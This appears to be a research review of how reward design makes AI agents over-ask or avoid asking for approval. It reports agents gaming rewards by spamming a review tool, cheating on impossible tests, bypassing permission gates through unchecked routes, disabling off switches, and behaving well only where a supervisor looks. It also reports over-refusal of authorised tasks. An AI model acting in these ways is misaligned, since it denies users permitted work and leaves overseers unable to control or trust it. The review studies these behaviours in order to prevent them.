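A designer can detect bonus-seeking by counting repeated requests and sorting the rest by content. *InfoPO* (2026) separates targeted questions, which ask for a particular missing item such as an order number, from generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" A designer can similarly separate permission requests that name an action and its effect from those that ask only whether to continue.

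### The slide-making agent

The closest documented collapse involved an agent that made business presentations. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 14 tools for researching, writing and editing slides. After each action, the agent's reward was the change in the presentation's quality score plus a small adjustment: +0.01 for a successful action, −0.02 for a failed one and +0.1 for successfully finishing.

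One tool reviewed the slides and returned success whatever state they were in. After 200 training steps, the agent was useful, finishing 95.8% of its presentations with an average quality of 0.724. At step 300, it took two productive actions and then called the review tool on the remaining 33 turns of an attempt. At step 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns. It made no slides and scored 0.0 for quality, but collected 35 bonuses of 0.01, for a total reward of 0.35.

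Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam give three causes:

- The success bonus made tools that could not fail attractive.
- The training had no penalty for drifting away from the original model.
- The algorithm compared only two attempts at a time, so it recorded which one scored higher but not by how much.

The third cause helps explain how a bonus of 0.01 could matter, since a lead of 0.01 counted as much as a lead of 0.5.

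Finishing presentations would have earned more reward on average than endless reviewing. The changes in quality over an attempt add up to the final quality, so an average presentation from step 200 would have earned about 0.72 before any bonuses, twice what the reviewing agent collected. The agent still settled on reviewing, which carried no risk. Penalties may have contributed more than the bonus did, because the training score also subtracted 1.0 for a failed tool call and 2.0 for output that the program could not read, and a properly written review call avoided both.

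Judging by the log, training seemed to be going well throughout. Average reward rose from −0.95 in the first 50 steps to about −0.1 after step 500, mostly because penalties disappeared. The researchers first took the varied scores around step 300 as a sign of diverse behaviour, and only later traced them to habits left over from the original model. Plotting each tool's share of calls beside the quality score would have revealed the collapse sooner.

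The review tool resembled an approval action only in that calls to it never failed and each earned a small reward. Nobody answered, no action depended on the result, and the agent needed no permission to make slides. The researchers did not rerun the training with one cause removed, so the case shows that these conditions together can produce a collapse, but not how much each contributed.

### An approver who always says yes

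A simulated approver that approves everything is easy to build and never delays training. If requests are penalised and the scorer still penalises approved harm, asking this approver only lowers the reward. Without a penalty for requests, asking and acting earn the same reward, so training does not remove a habit of asking that the model already had. Any bonus for asking then makes asking every time the policy with the highest reward.

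The approval rate in the log will be near 100% for safe and dangerous actions alike. Requests may also become less detailed over time, because the answer no longer depends on what they contain. The evidence for this feature is indirect. The review tool and the cooperative simulated user both gave favourable responses too easily, but neither granted permission. No published experiment seems to have varied only how readily an approver agrees.

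### Approval that cancels the penalty

A designer might reasonably decide not to penalise an agent for harm that the approver allowed. Asking then works like insurance, because the agent takes the penalty for asking and, if the request is approved, avoids any penalty for harm that follows.

In this example, an action has a 50% chance of being unwanted, and the values are still *V* = 1, *dL* = 4 and *c* = 0.02. As before, an unwanted action earns nothing even if it goes ahead.

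| The agent's choice | Average reward | Chance that an unwanted action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the action | 0 | 0% |
| Act without asking | −1.50 | 50% |
| Ask a perfect approver | 0.48 | 0% |
| Ask an approver who always says yes; scorer penalises harm | −1.52 | 50% |
| Ask an approver who always says yes; scorer excuses harm | 0.48 | 50% |

Under the insurance rule, the agent earns 0.48 whether the approver is perfect or approves everything. The reward log therefore looks the same in both cases, even though the second approver lets through every unwanted action. The rule also gives the agent a reason to propose actions it would otherwise drop. With a penalty of 0.02 per request, asking raises its expected reward whenever the action has more than a 2% chance of being wanted. These extra requests only waste time if the approver is perfect, but they cause harm if the approver always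 agrees.

A designer has to record harm separately from reward to see this pattern. When it occurs, harm is concentrated in approved actions while the logged penalties approach zero. So far, the argument that this feature leads to asking about everything is based only on arithmetic, and no training run yet supports it.

### Training tasks in which nearly every action is risky

A designer who wants to teach an agent to ask may fill the training set with actions that need approval. An agent that always asks then loses little reward compared with one that asks selectively. Suppose each request carries a penalty of 0.5 and the agent handles 100 actions. If 95 need approval, always asking makes five unnecessary requests and loses 2.5 in reward. If only 20 need approval, it makes 80 and loses 40. The first training set also has only five examples from which the agent could learn which actions are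 safe to take without asking.

Most evidence for this feature comes from finished models. *AgentBoundary* (2026) defines over-refusal as failing an authorised, harmless task because the agent refuses, stops or avoids a safe step that the task requires, excluding failures due to lack of skill. According to Pochampally, *AgentBoundary* found that models block unauthorised actions well but often refuse authorised ones that look risky.

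Pochampally's own test found a similarly blunt response to a single cue. When the user's instruction no longer explicitly requested an action, the rate at which models acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of human annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Neither result links the behaviour to the mix of training tasks. Testing for that link would require training the same model on different mixes.

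To detect over-asking, measure the request rate on the few actions that are safe without approval. The overall request rate is a poor guide, because an agent should ask about 95% of actions if 95% of them need approval. If the training set has too few safe actions to estimate the rate on them, that alone shows that the mix is lopsided toward actions that need approval.

### What constant requests do to the approver

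Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later announcement. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites warnings from older human-factors research that frequent confirmation prompts lead people to trust the machine too readily and tune out its alarms.

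The 93% acceptance rate does not prove that the reviewers were inattentive. A perfect reviewer would also have accepted 93% of the prompts if users wanted the actions in that share of them. Judging the reviewers requires knowing which actions they should have refused.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a simulation in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them. A third set four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

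| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least, largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, 133 followed a participant's approval. The gap between the rules and full manual approval remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap with automated review did not. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

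Fatigue alone does not easily explain these results. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to wear many people down. The rules group's approval rate is not strictly comparable, though, because its members saw only the actions they had chosen to review. Still, even fresh reviewers who saw every action approved two-fifths of the actions that nobody had asked for. An agent that over-asks therefore adds prompts to a review process that already lets through much of the overreach.

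Needless requests can also lead a user to waive approval altogether. In one scenario from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file the user added that morning. The agent asks for confirmation anyway, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note for future sessions that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". This note turns a complaint about one unnecessary question into a standing waiver for much more serious actions.

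### How automatic approval changes the reward

An approver's habits can affect training directly, as they might in a system like Composer's that turns users' reactions into rewards within hours. They can also affect it through a simulated approver built from records of human decisions. If 93% of those decisions are approvals, a program that approves everything will match 93% of them and look accurate.

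An approver who tires and starts approving everything can cause either over-asking or ask-avoidance, depending on the scorer. The earlier approver wrongly refused 20% of wanted actions, which put the threshold for asking at 5.2% when the penalty for asking was 0.02. If this approver starts approving everything and the scorer excuses approved harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so the agent asks more often and tires the approver further. If the scorer penalises approved harm, the agent learns to stop asking.

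An automated reviewer does not get tired, but it can still make asking too attractive. In a test on 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of a separate set of 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With those error rates and a penalty of 0.02 for asking, an agent in the worked example would do best to ask whenever an action has more than about a 0.7% chance of being unwanted, even if the scorer also penalises harm from approved actions.

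In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for instance by treating one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. A session full of routine approvals may give this kind of classifier more chances to make that mistake.

### Direct evidence, and the case for imitation and instructions

There is little direct evidence that training has taught an agent to over-ask for permission. The closest case is Composer, but it asked clarification questions rather than for permission. Developers have published more about the opposite failure, acting without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, a safety report released with the model, has sections on user confirmations and on accidental destruction of data. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi judges OpenAI good at training models to check before particular actions.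 The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the card also documents the model carrying out destructive actions instead of asking. OpenAI reports significantly fewer misaligned and potentially destructive actions for the later GPT-6 Astra. Either better judgement or more frequent asking could explain that drop, so it does not show whether Astra over-asks.

Models may instead over-ask because they imitate the polite, question-filled conversations in their earlier training, or because their instructions encourage it. Some have the habit before they receive any task reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a general chat model on dialogues in which it had to work out which object a user meant. The model was no more accurate than a version that never asked (78.2% against 79.2%), and its questions lowered its average reward from 0.584 to 0.486.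 Most of the questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the shopping cart, and only a handful asked which object the user meant.

Reinforcement learning can reduce over-asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small model asked an average of 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 afterwards, and the agent it assisted completed more tasks. Larger models without this training asked between 2.7 and 5.1.

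Instructions also strongly affect how often agents ask. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents either a permissive or a conservative prompt about asking. With the permissive prompt, agents asked many questions even when the task was fully specified, mostly about style, information they already had, or matters outside the task. The conservative prompt removed much of this, but agents then often silently chose a default when the task was ambiguous. Rates also differ between models given the same tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models asked needless questions on 2.6% to 17.3% of clear tasks.

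Composer's behaviour shifted during training and stabilised after the team changed the reward, which imitation cannot easily explain. But when a chat model offers to fill a shopping cart before it has received any task reward, penalties cannot be the cause. A model can also learn the habit by imitation and keep it because the reward does not penalise requests. Comparing the request rate at step zero with the rate at later checkpoints, under the same prompt, shows how much the model asked before training and how much training added.

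## Reward and environment features that lead to not asking

An agent learns to avoid asking when a request can delay or forfeit a reward it could have earned by acting. Many of the design choices that create this incentive look harmless, and some are omissions.

### Reward for completion alone

A scorer that checks only whether the agent finished the task discourages asking most strongly about the actions that most need approval. It gives a reward of *V* = 1 even if the user did not want the action that finished the task, so acting without asking always earns 1. Asking a perfect approver earns (1 − *p*) − *c* on average, where *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted and *c* is the deduction for asking, because the agent gives up the reward whenever the answer is no. Even without *c*, asking lowers the expected reward by 0.02 for an action with a 2% chance of being unwanted and by 0.5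 for an action with a 50% chance.

A scorer that neither rewards nor penalizes unwanted actions is only slightly better. If asking doesn't lower the agent's reward and the approver makes no mistakes, asking first and acting without asking earn the same. If asking lowers the reward at all, or the approver sometimes refuses actions it should allow, acting without asking earns more.

A completion reward gives an agent more reason to ask clarification questions than to request approval, because the answers can help it finish the task correctly, while permission rarely does. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, better asking was associated with more completed tasks. Even for clarification questions, though, they added a condition to their reward to prevent policies that never ask. They evidently expected such policies to emerge otherwise, but they do not show that this would have happened.

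### No simulated user to return to

The July 2026 essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* considers an agent that has run out of legitimate ways to solve a coding problem, perhaps because the problem has no solution. The agent could tell the user that it is stuck, or it could look for an illegitimate way past the tests. If the environment has no simulated user, a report reaches nobody and never earns a reward, but continuing sometimes earns one. An agent trained in many such environments could learn never to stop and report that it is stuck.

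The essay argues that adding a few tasks that reward giving up may not solve the problem. A designer might ask for a bug fix in a repository that does not exist, or an edit to a missing file, and reward the agent for pointing this out. The agent discovers these problems almost immediately. If training never includes a task that proves impossible only after very long work, the agent can learn that reporting a block earns a reward early in a task but never late. Training could even make a model stop reporting blocks honestly in long tasks, if it did so initially, because it would earn nothing for doing so.

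An agent with the same problem in its approval training would ask about risky actions early in a task and stop asking later. Its average request rate could look normal, so a designer would need to compare rates at different points in the task.

The argument depends on persistence sometimes earning a reward. If a task is impossible and its grader accepts only legitimate solutions, reporting the problem and persisting both earn zero. Leaving out the simulated user is therefore most harmful when longer effort often succeeds legitimately, or when the grader accepts illegitimate solutions.

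The essay gives two examples of how easily careful people produce flawed graders. The research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its set of expert-reviewed math problems. OpenAI audited part of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features the task description never mentioned. Both sets are meant for testing models, but a model trained on tasks with similar flaws could often earn the reward only by gaming the grader.

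### Simulated users who disagree

Including a simulated user in every environment might not be enough either. A software engineer can have many good reasons to go back to a manager, such as to object to a bad request, clarify an unclear one, or mention a small change. In training, the people who build each environment decide which of these responses earn a reward. They include employees, contractors and outside data companies, and *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that their decisions often conflict.

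An agent could handle the conflict by recognising each environment and learning its rules. When it cannot recognise the environment, its best fallback, according to the essay, is to keep working on the task. Training with inconsistent simulated users would therefore teach the agent to persist, even if each simulated user rewarded it for some kinds of return to the user.

Suppose only 30% of environments reward an agent for consulting the user when it has good reason to. If the agent cannot tell which environments those are, consulting earns 0.3 on average, and continuing without asking earns more whenever it has a better than 30% chance of passing the grader. If every environment rewarded justified consultation, continuing without asking could never earn more.

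The author compares this to an older problem with training on human ratings. Raters disagreed about what made a good answer, so models learned to give vague answers that most raters would accept.

The author calls these ideas speculative and has "no direct evidence" that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. The author argues that they may be inconsistent because many different vendors build environments, and because simple domains such as mathematics would not expose the need for a realistic user. The author also notes that some people report constant misbehaviour from models while others see almost none, which would make sense if their work resembled different training environments. Differences in task difficulty or instructions could explain those reports equally well.

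The essay offers a competing explanation, which is that training tasks are usually hard enough that the model fails most attempts, and repeated failure may produce an internal state that functions like desperation. Training could then strengthen that state even when the successful attempts contain no cheating. One reader objected that an intelligent agent should look for unusual methods when ordinary ones fail, and that the problem is what the agent is willing to try. Another replied that only important problems justify such efforts, and that the agent should often tell the user what it has tried and the risks of the remaining options.

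Trinh and colleagues found that a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and the reverse was also true. Asking habits can therefore carry over between domains, at least when the same designers define good asking in both. The result doesn't show whether they carry over when designers disagree about what good asking is.

### Impatient simulated users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compares training with patient and impatient users. The researchers took detailed image descriptions, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and trained a small language model to recover them by asking questions. The model's reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description.

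The researchers trained one version of the model with a patient simulated user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop at any time and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. In both cases, the training program had the model ask one question per missing detail for as long as the user kept answering. At test time, the researchers compared this fixed asking with open asking, in which the model decided before each question whether to continue.

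| User in training | User in testing | Drop in answered questions under open asking |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 1.86 |
| Impatient | Patient | 4.78 |
| Patient | Impatient | 0.45 (not statistically significant) |
| Impatient | Impatient | 2.27 |

The test descriptions had about 8.6 missing details on average, so with a patient user, the patient-trained model got answers to about 6.7 questions and the impatient-trained model to about 3.8, although the user would have answered more. Stopping early reduced the recovery of missing details by 7 to 13 percentage points across the four combinations. The impatient-trained model also did worse with impatient test users when asking was open, recovering 57.7% of the missing details, compared with 61.9% for the patient-trained model.

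Neither model chose when to stop during training, so the reward cannot have taught that decision directly. If early endings in training affected it, they did so indirectly. Each version was trained only once, and the error estimates cover variation between test images but not between training runs, so chance differences in training could account for some of the gap. Both versions also asked more than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it had the choice. Impatience may have limited how much the model learned to ask, but it did not train a model that already asked well to stop.

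*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) gives better evidence that training only the content of questions can make a model stop asking too early. The researchers trained the same model to gather information using different signals. When trained only on comparisons between better and worse questions, the model covered more of what it needed but stopped too early. When trained only on comparisons that favoured asking over stopping while work remained, it almost never stopped. When trained on both, it kept asking while work remained, but once the work was finished it stopped only half as often as an imitation-trained version.

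An impatient approver could do more harm than an impatient user who answers clarification questions. The agent can still make its best guess without the user's answer, but a gated action stays blocked without a reply from the approver, so ignoring a request has the same effect as refusing it. In the earlier worked example, once the refusal rate reached 31%, bypassing the approval gate earned more reward than asking, even with no penalty for asking. An approver who ignores a third of requests exceeds that rate.

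### Few tasks that need several questions

*When to Ask, When to Answer* also describes training an agent on its object-identification dialogues. The agent earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, lost 0.1 for each question, and could ask at most three. The researchers first trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner. They then continued training it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, and repeated this five times with different random seeds.

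Few tasks needed several questions. Of the 11,082 training dialogues, 7,405 needed no question, 2,613 needed one, 840 needed two and 162 needed three. The other 62 needed more than three or had no solution.

In one of the five runs, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 dialogues. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the test dialogues that needed more. Its average reward was 0.881, below the 0.938 of the imitation-trained model it had started from.

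The reward favoured asking a second question when the first left two possible objects, because a guess then earned zero on average, while a question that settled the matter earned 0.9. But only about 9% of the training dialogues needed a second question, so never asking one reduced the average reward by only about 0.08. GRPO also gave every step in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question followed by a redundant one got no more credit than the redundant one. With so few examples and such coarse credit, an agent can by chance lose a habit that raises its reward.

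Scarcity alone did not determine the outcome, because the agent mostly kept asking second questions in the other four runs, which used the same dialogues. The pattern appeared with ArCHer as well as GRPO. After training with ArCHer, the agent asked the right number of questions in 64.7% of the two-question test dialogues, down from 89.1% before reinforcement learning. A third method kept the language model fixed and trained only a small component that chose between asking and answering. With this method, the agent continued to ask second questions in all five runs.

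The GRPO results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. On the test dialogues, the agent asked at least one question in every ambiguous case in all five runs. But on a separate set of 960 development dialogues, the reported average and spread imply that in one run it never asked. This makes it harder to say how common the failure was.

Adding 18,600 synthetic dialogues, most of which needed two or three questions, raised the imitation-trained model's accuracy on multi-question test dialogues from 71% to 88%. The additions nearly tripled the training set, so the mix of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

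If no task in an approval environment contains more than one action that needs permission, the agent could learn to ask once and treat the reply as covering everything that follows. Tasks in which the approver allows one action and refuses the next would give the agent a reason to keep asking.

### Refusals that end the attempt

Some environments may end the attempt as soon as the approver says no. The agent then loses the reward for the remaining work as well as for the refused action.

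Suppose the agent is about to take an action with a 10% chance of being unwanted, and it still has to clear eight build outputs worth 1 each. As before, the expected penalty for harm is 4 and the penalty for asking is 0.02.

| The agent's choice | Average reward from the choice |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.50 |
| Ask, and continue after a refusal | 0.88 |
| Ask, and lose the remaining work after a refusal | 0.08 |

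Ending the attempt after a refusal makes asking, otherwise the best choice, much worse than acting. The agent can avoid most of the loss by saving its requests until the end, when little work remains. In real use, waiting would lose the time that early requests save. If a refusal also cancels rewards already earned, waiting does not help the agent either.

Ending attempts early might show up in the logs as requests bunched near their end. Designers usually end attempts early to save computing time, so they may not think of it as part of the reward. No experiment in this literature appears to have isolated its effect.

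### Gates that leave a route open

A gate can also teach ask-avoidance if it covers some routes to an effect but not others. While exploring, the agent may reach the effect by an uncovered route without planning to avoid approval. If the attempt succeeds, training makes that route more likely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that its classifier did not check 36.8% of the actions that changed something.

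An open route removes most of the penalty for going around. In the worked example, extra effort and the risk of detection made up 0.15 of the 0.25 penalty. If the open route takes no extra effort and the scorer never detects it, only the expected penalty of 0.10 for harm remains. Going around then earns more reward than asking whenever asking reduces reward by more than 0.10.

In this case, the gate's log may look reassuring because it shows fewer requests and refusals as training proceeds. A designer can find the problem by recording the protected effects themselves, such as the loss of irreplaceable files, and checking whether each one was approved beforehand.

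### Whether training is the cause

None of these experiments changed one feature of an approval system and then counted permission requests, so the case that training causes ask-avoidance relies on evidence about related behaviour, much of it cheating on tests.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether rewarding completed tasks is enough to make agents persist no matter what. They trained two versions of a 20-billion-parameter model on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The training program restored the original tests before grading, so the model could not pass by editing them. They then ran the models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass these tests only by cheating, and it is prompted to stop if it finds a flawed test, so the right response is close to stopping and reporting.

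On the benchmark's software-repair tasks, both versions cheated less after this training than before it. On its shorter programming tasks, the cheating rate stayed at 0.5% for one version and rose to 6.4% for the other. Similar models trained on tasks where cheating earned a reward reached 52% and 13%. This is good evidence that rewarding illegitimate solutions teaches a model to use them, and that a completion reward leads to much less cheating when the grader is hard to fool.

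The experiment is weaker evidence that ordinary training leaves an agent willing to stop. Each version had only one training run on the ordinary tasks, lasting 50 steps. ImpossibleBench also counts only successful cheating, so a model that tried to cheat and failed gets the same score as one that stopped and explained the problem. The explicit instruction to stop may have suppressed persistence that would appear without it. On a third benchmark, whose prompts reveal an easily exploited grading rule, ordinary training raised one version's cheating rate from 23% to 30%.

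Another result from Khursheed and colleagues supports part of the simulated-user argument. They added short conversations to training that rewarded cheating. In those conversations, they rewarded the model for following rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. The conversations made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in training, but they did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench. Rewarding an agent for good conduct in short exchanges may likewise fail to make it report problems during long tasks.

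*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, used illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four task families. However, everything after the initial training differed between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, much less that of a particular feature such as a missing simulated user.

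Thaman also changed the environment while keeping the models the same. Closing off shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models completed the tasks. When the tasks were made harder, so that the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. An agent that bypasses an approval gate in real use may therefore have learned to do so in training, or it may have encountered an easier shortcut or a harder task than any in training.

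## How different learning algorithms respond to blocked actions

The reward calculations so far assume that training moves an agent toward the choice that earns the most reward. That assumption can fail when a supervisor changes the agent's actions. With the same reward, some learning algorithms then produce agents that avoid the supervisor, while others produce agents that behave as if no supervisor existed.

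### Early work on interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Going out therefore yields an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator never meant to discourage it from going out.

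"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a safely interruptible agent as one that, despite interruptions, can still learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the paper's method, the operator temporarily takes over the choice of actions. The agent does not observe the interruption, and the training data look as if it had picked those actions itself.

Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the best uninterrupted policy is worth 2, and a policy that avoids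 the state where interruptions happen is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first policy is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour chooses the second. A small change to Sarsa's update makes it safely interruptible. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible for methods that adjust a policy directly, as most language-model training does.

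*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning algorithms on a small grid where the agent had a 50% chance of being stopped on its way to a goal, unless it took a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which adjusts a policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on modifying it to learn from the action that was carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

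### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put these cases into one model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in state *s* takes action *a*, receives reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*<sub>S</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Its policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it chooses *a* in *s*. The return from an episode is *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

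"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" adds one term to the standard Markov decision process, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. With no supervisor, this equals π(*a* | *s*). If a gate turns every attempted deletion into doing nothing, then *P*<sub>A</sub>(delete | π, *s*) = 0 for every policy, and the probability of doing nothing rises by π(delete | *s*). Because *P*<sub>A</sub> depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in some other state before letting it act.

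An agent has two ways to lose less reward to such a supervisor. It can steer toward states with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an adversarial state incentive. It can also choose actions, or shape its policy, so that the supervisor does not intervene now. They call the motive for this an adversarial policy incentive, and cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

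### Which objectives take the supervisor into account

Direct reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest average return when the executed actions come from *P*<sub>A</sub>. Evolution strategies do this by trying whole policies and favouring those with higher total reward. The best policy under this objective is the one that performs best with the supervisor present, so both incentives apply.

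Q-learning instead looks for values *Q*(*s*, *a*) that satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and *a*′ is the next action. *P*<sub>A</sub> appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the policy that would be best without the supervisor. When a gate replaces a deletion with doing nothing, Q-learning updates its estimate for doing nothing, and its estimate for deleting stays the same.

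Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Langlois and Everitt point out that the next action *a*′ can be drawn from two distributions. "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the agent's own policy π and learns the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action the supervisor let through, drawn from *P*<sub>A</sub>, so it accounts for supervision in later steps but not in the current one.

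| Method | Steers toward less supervised states | Chooses actions that escape supervision now |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Q-learning | No | No |

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn about the policy they are currently following. Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy but still ignores the supervisor, so this cannot explain the difference.

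The guarantees for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa also require every action to be carried out repeatedly in every state. A gate that always blocks deletion breaks this condition, so the guarantees can't be used to predict what the agent will do. The agent's estimate for deleting stays at its initial value. Empirical Sarsa has the further problem that its two equations have no solution in some environments.

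### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

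All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Learned by empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Learned by evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
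| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Agents trained with evolution strategies scored highest by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable, because its repeated attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

They also used two environments from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch environment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Virtual Sarsa began disabling the switch more often late in training, which the researchers attributed to instability. In the other environment, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions then became random. Here the results reversed, with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drinking the whisky and the other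 two avoiding it. An algorithm that disregards a supervisor's changes to its actions will, by default, also disregard damage to its own ability to act.

### How GRPO scores attempts

Language-model agents rarely learn by Q-learning. Many learn by GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second model to predict rewards. If attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts at the same task earns reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, its advantage is

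*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The whole-episode form applies this one number to everything the model wrote during the attempt. Training makes those words more likely if *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most versions also limit how far each update can go and penalise drift from a reference model.

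### Whether the reward-maximisation result covers GRPO

Neither of the two theory papers covers GRPO, so the following argument is an inference.

Write an attempt as a sequence of the model's actions and the environment's replies. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of two kinds of factor: π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *h*<sub>*t*</sub>), the chance that a model with weights θ takes action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> after history *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the chance of each reply given the history and the action. The gate and the approver belong to the second kind. Training changes θ, which appears only in the first kind, so the slope of the average reward is

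∇E[*r*] = E[*r* × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *h*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

where ∇ means the rate of change as θ changes. An algorithm can follow this slope by making the model's own actions more likely in proportion to the reward of the whole attempt. It needs no description of the gate, because the gate has already affected *r*. The average that rises is therefore the average with the gate in place, including any reward from going around it. Whole-episode methods should therefore fall on the same side as evolution strategies, with both incentives present.

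The argument assumes that training assigns credit to the action the model proposed, and that the gate's decision depends on the proposed action and the history, not on the model's internal probabilities. Language-model training normally satisfies the first assumption. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes the convention of training agents on their own actions and leaving out the environment's output.

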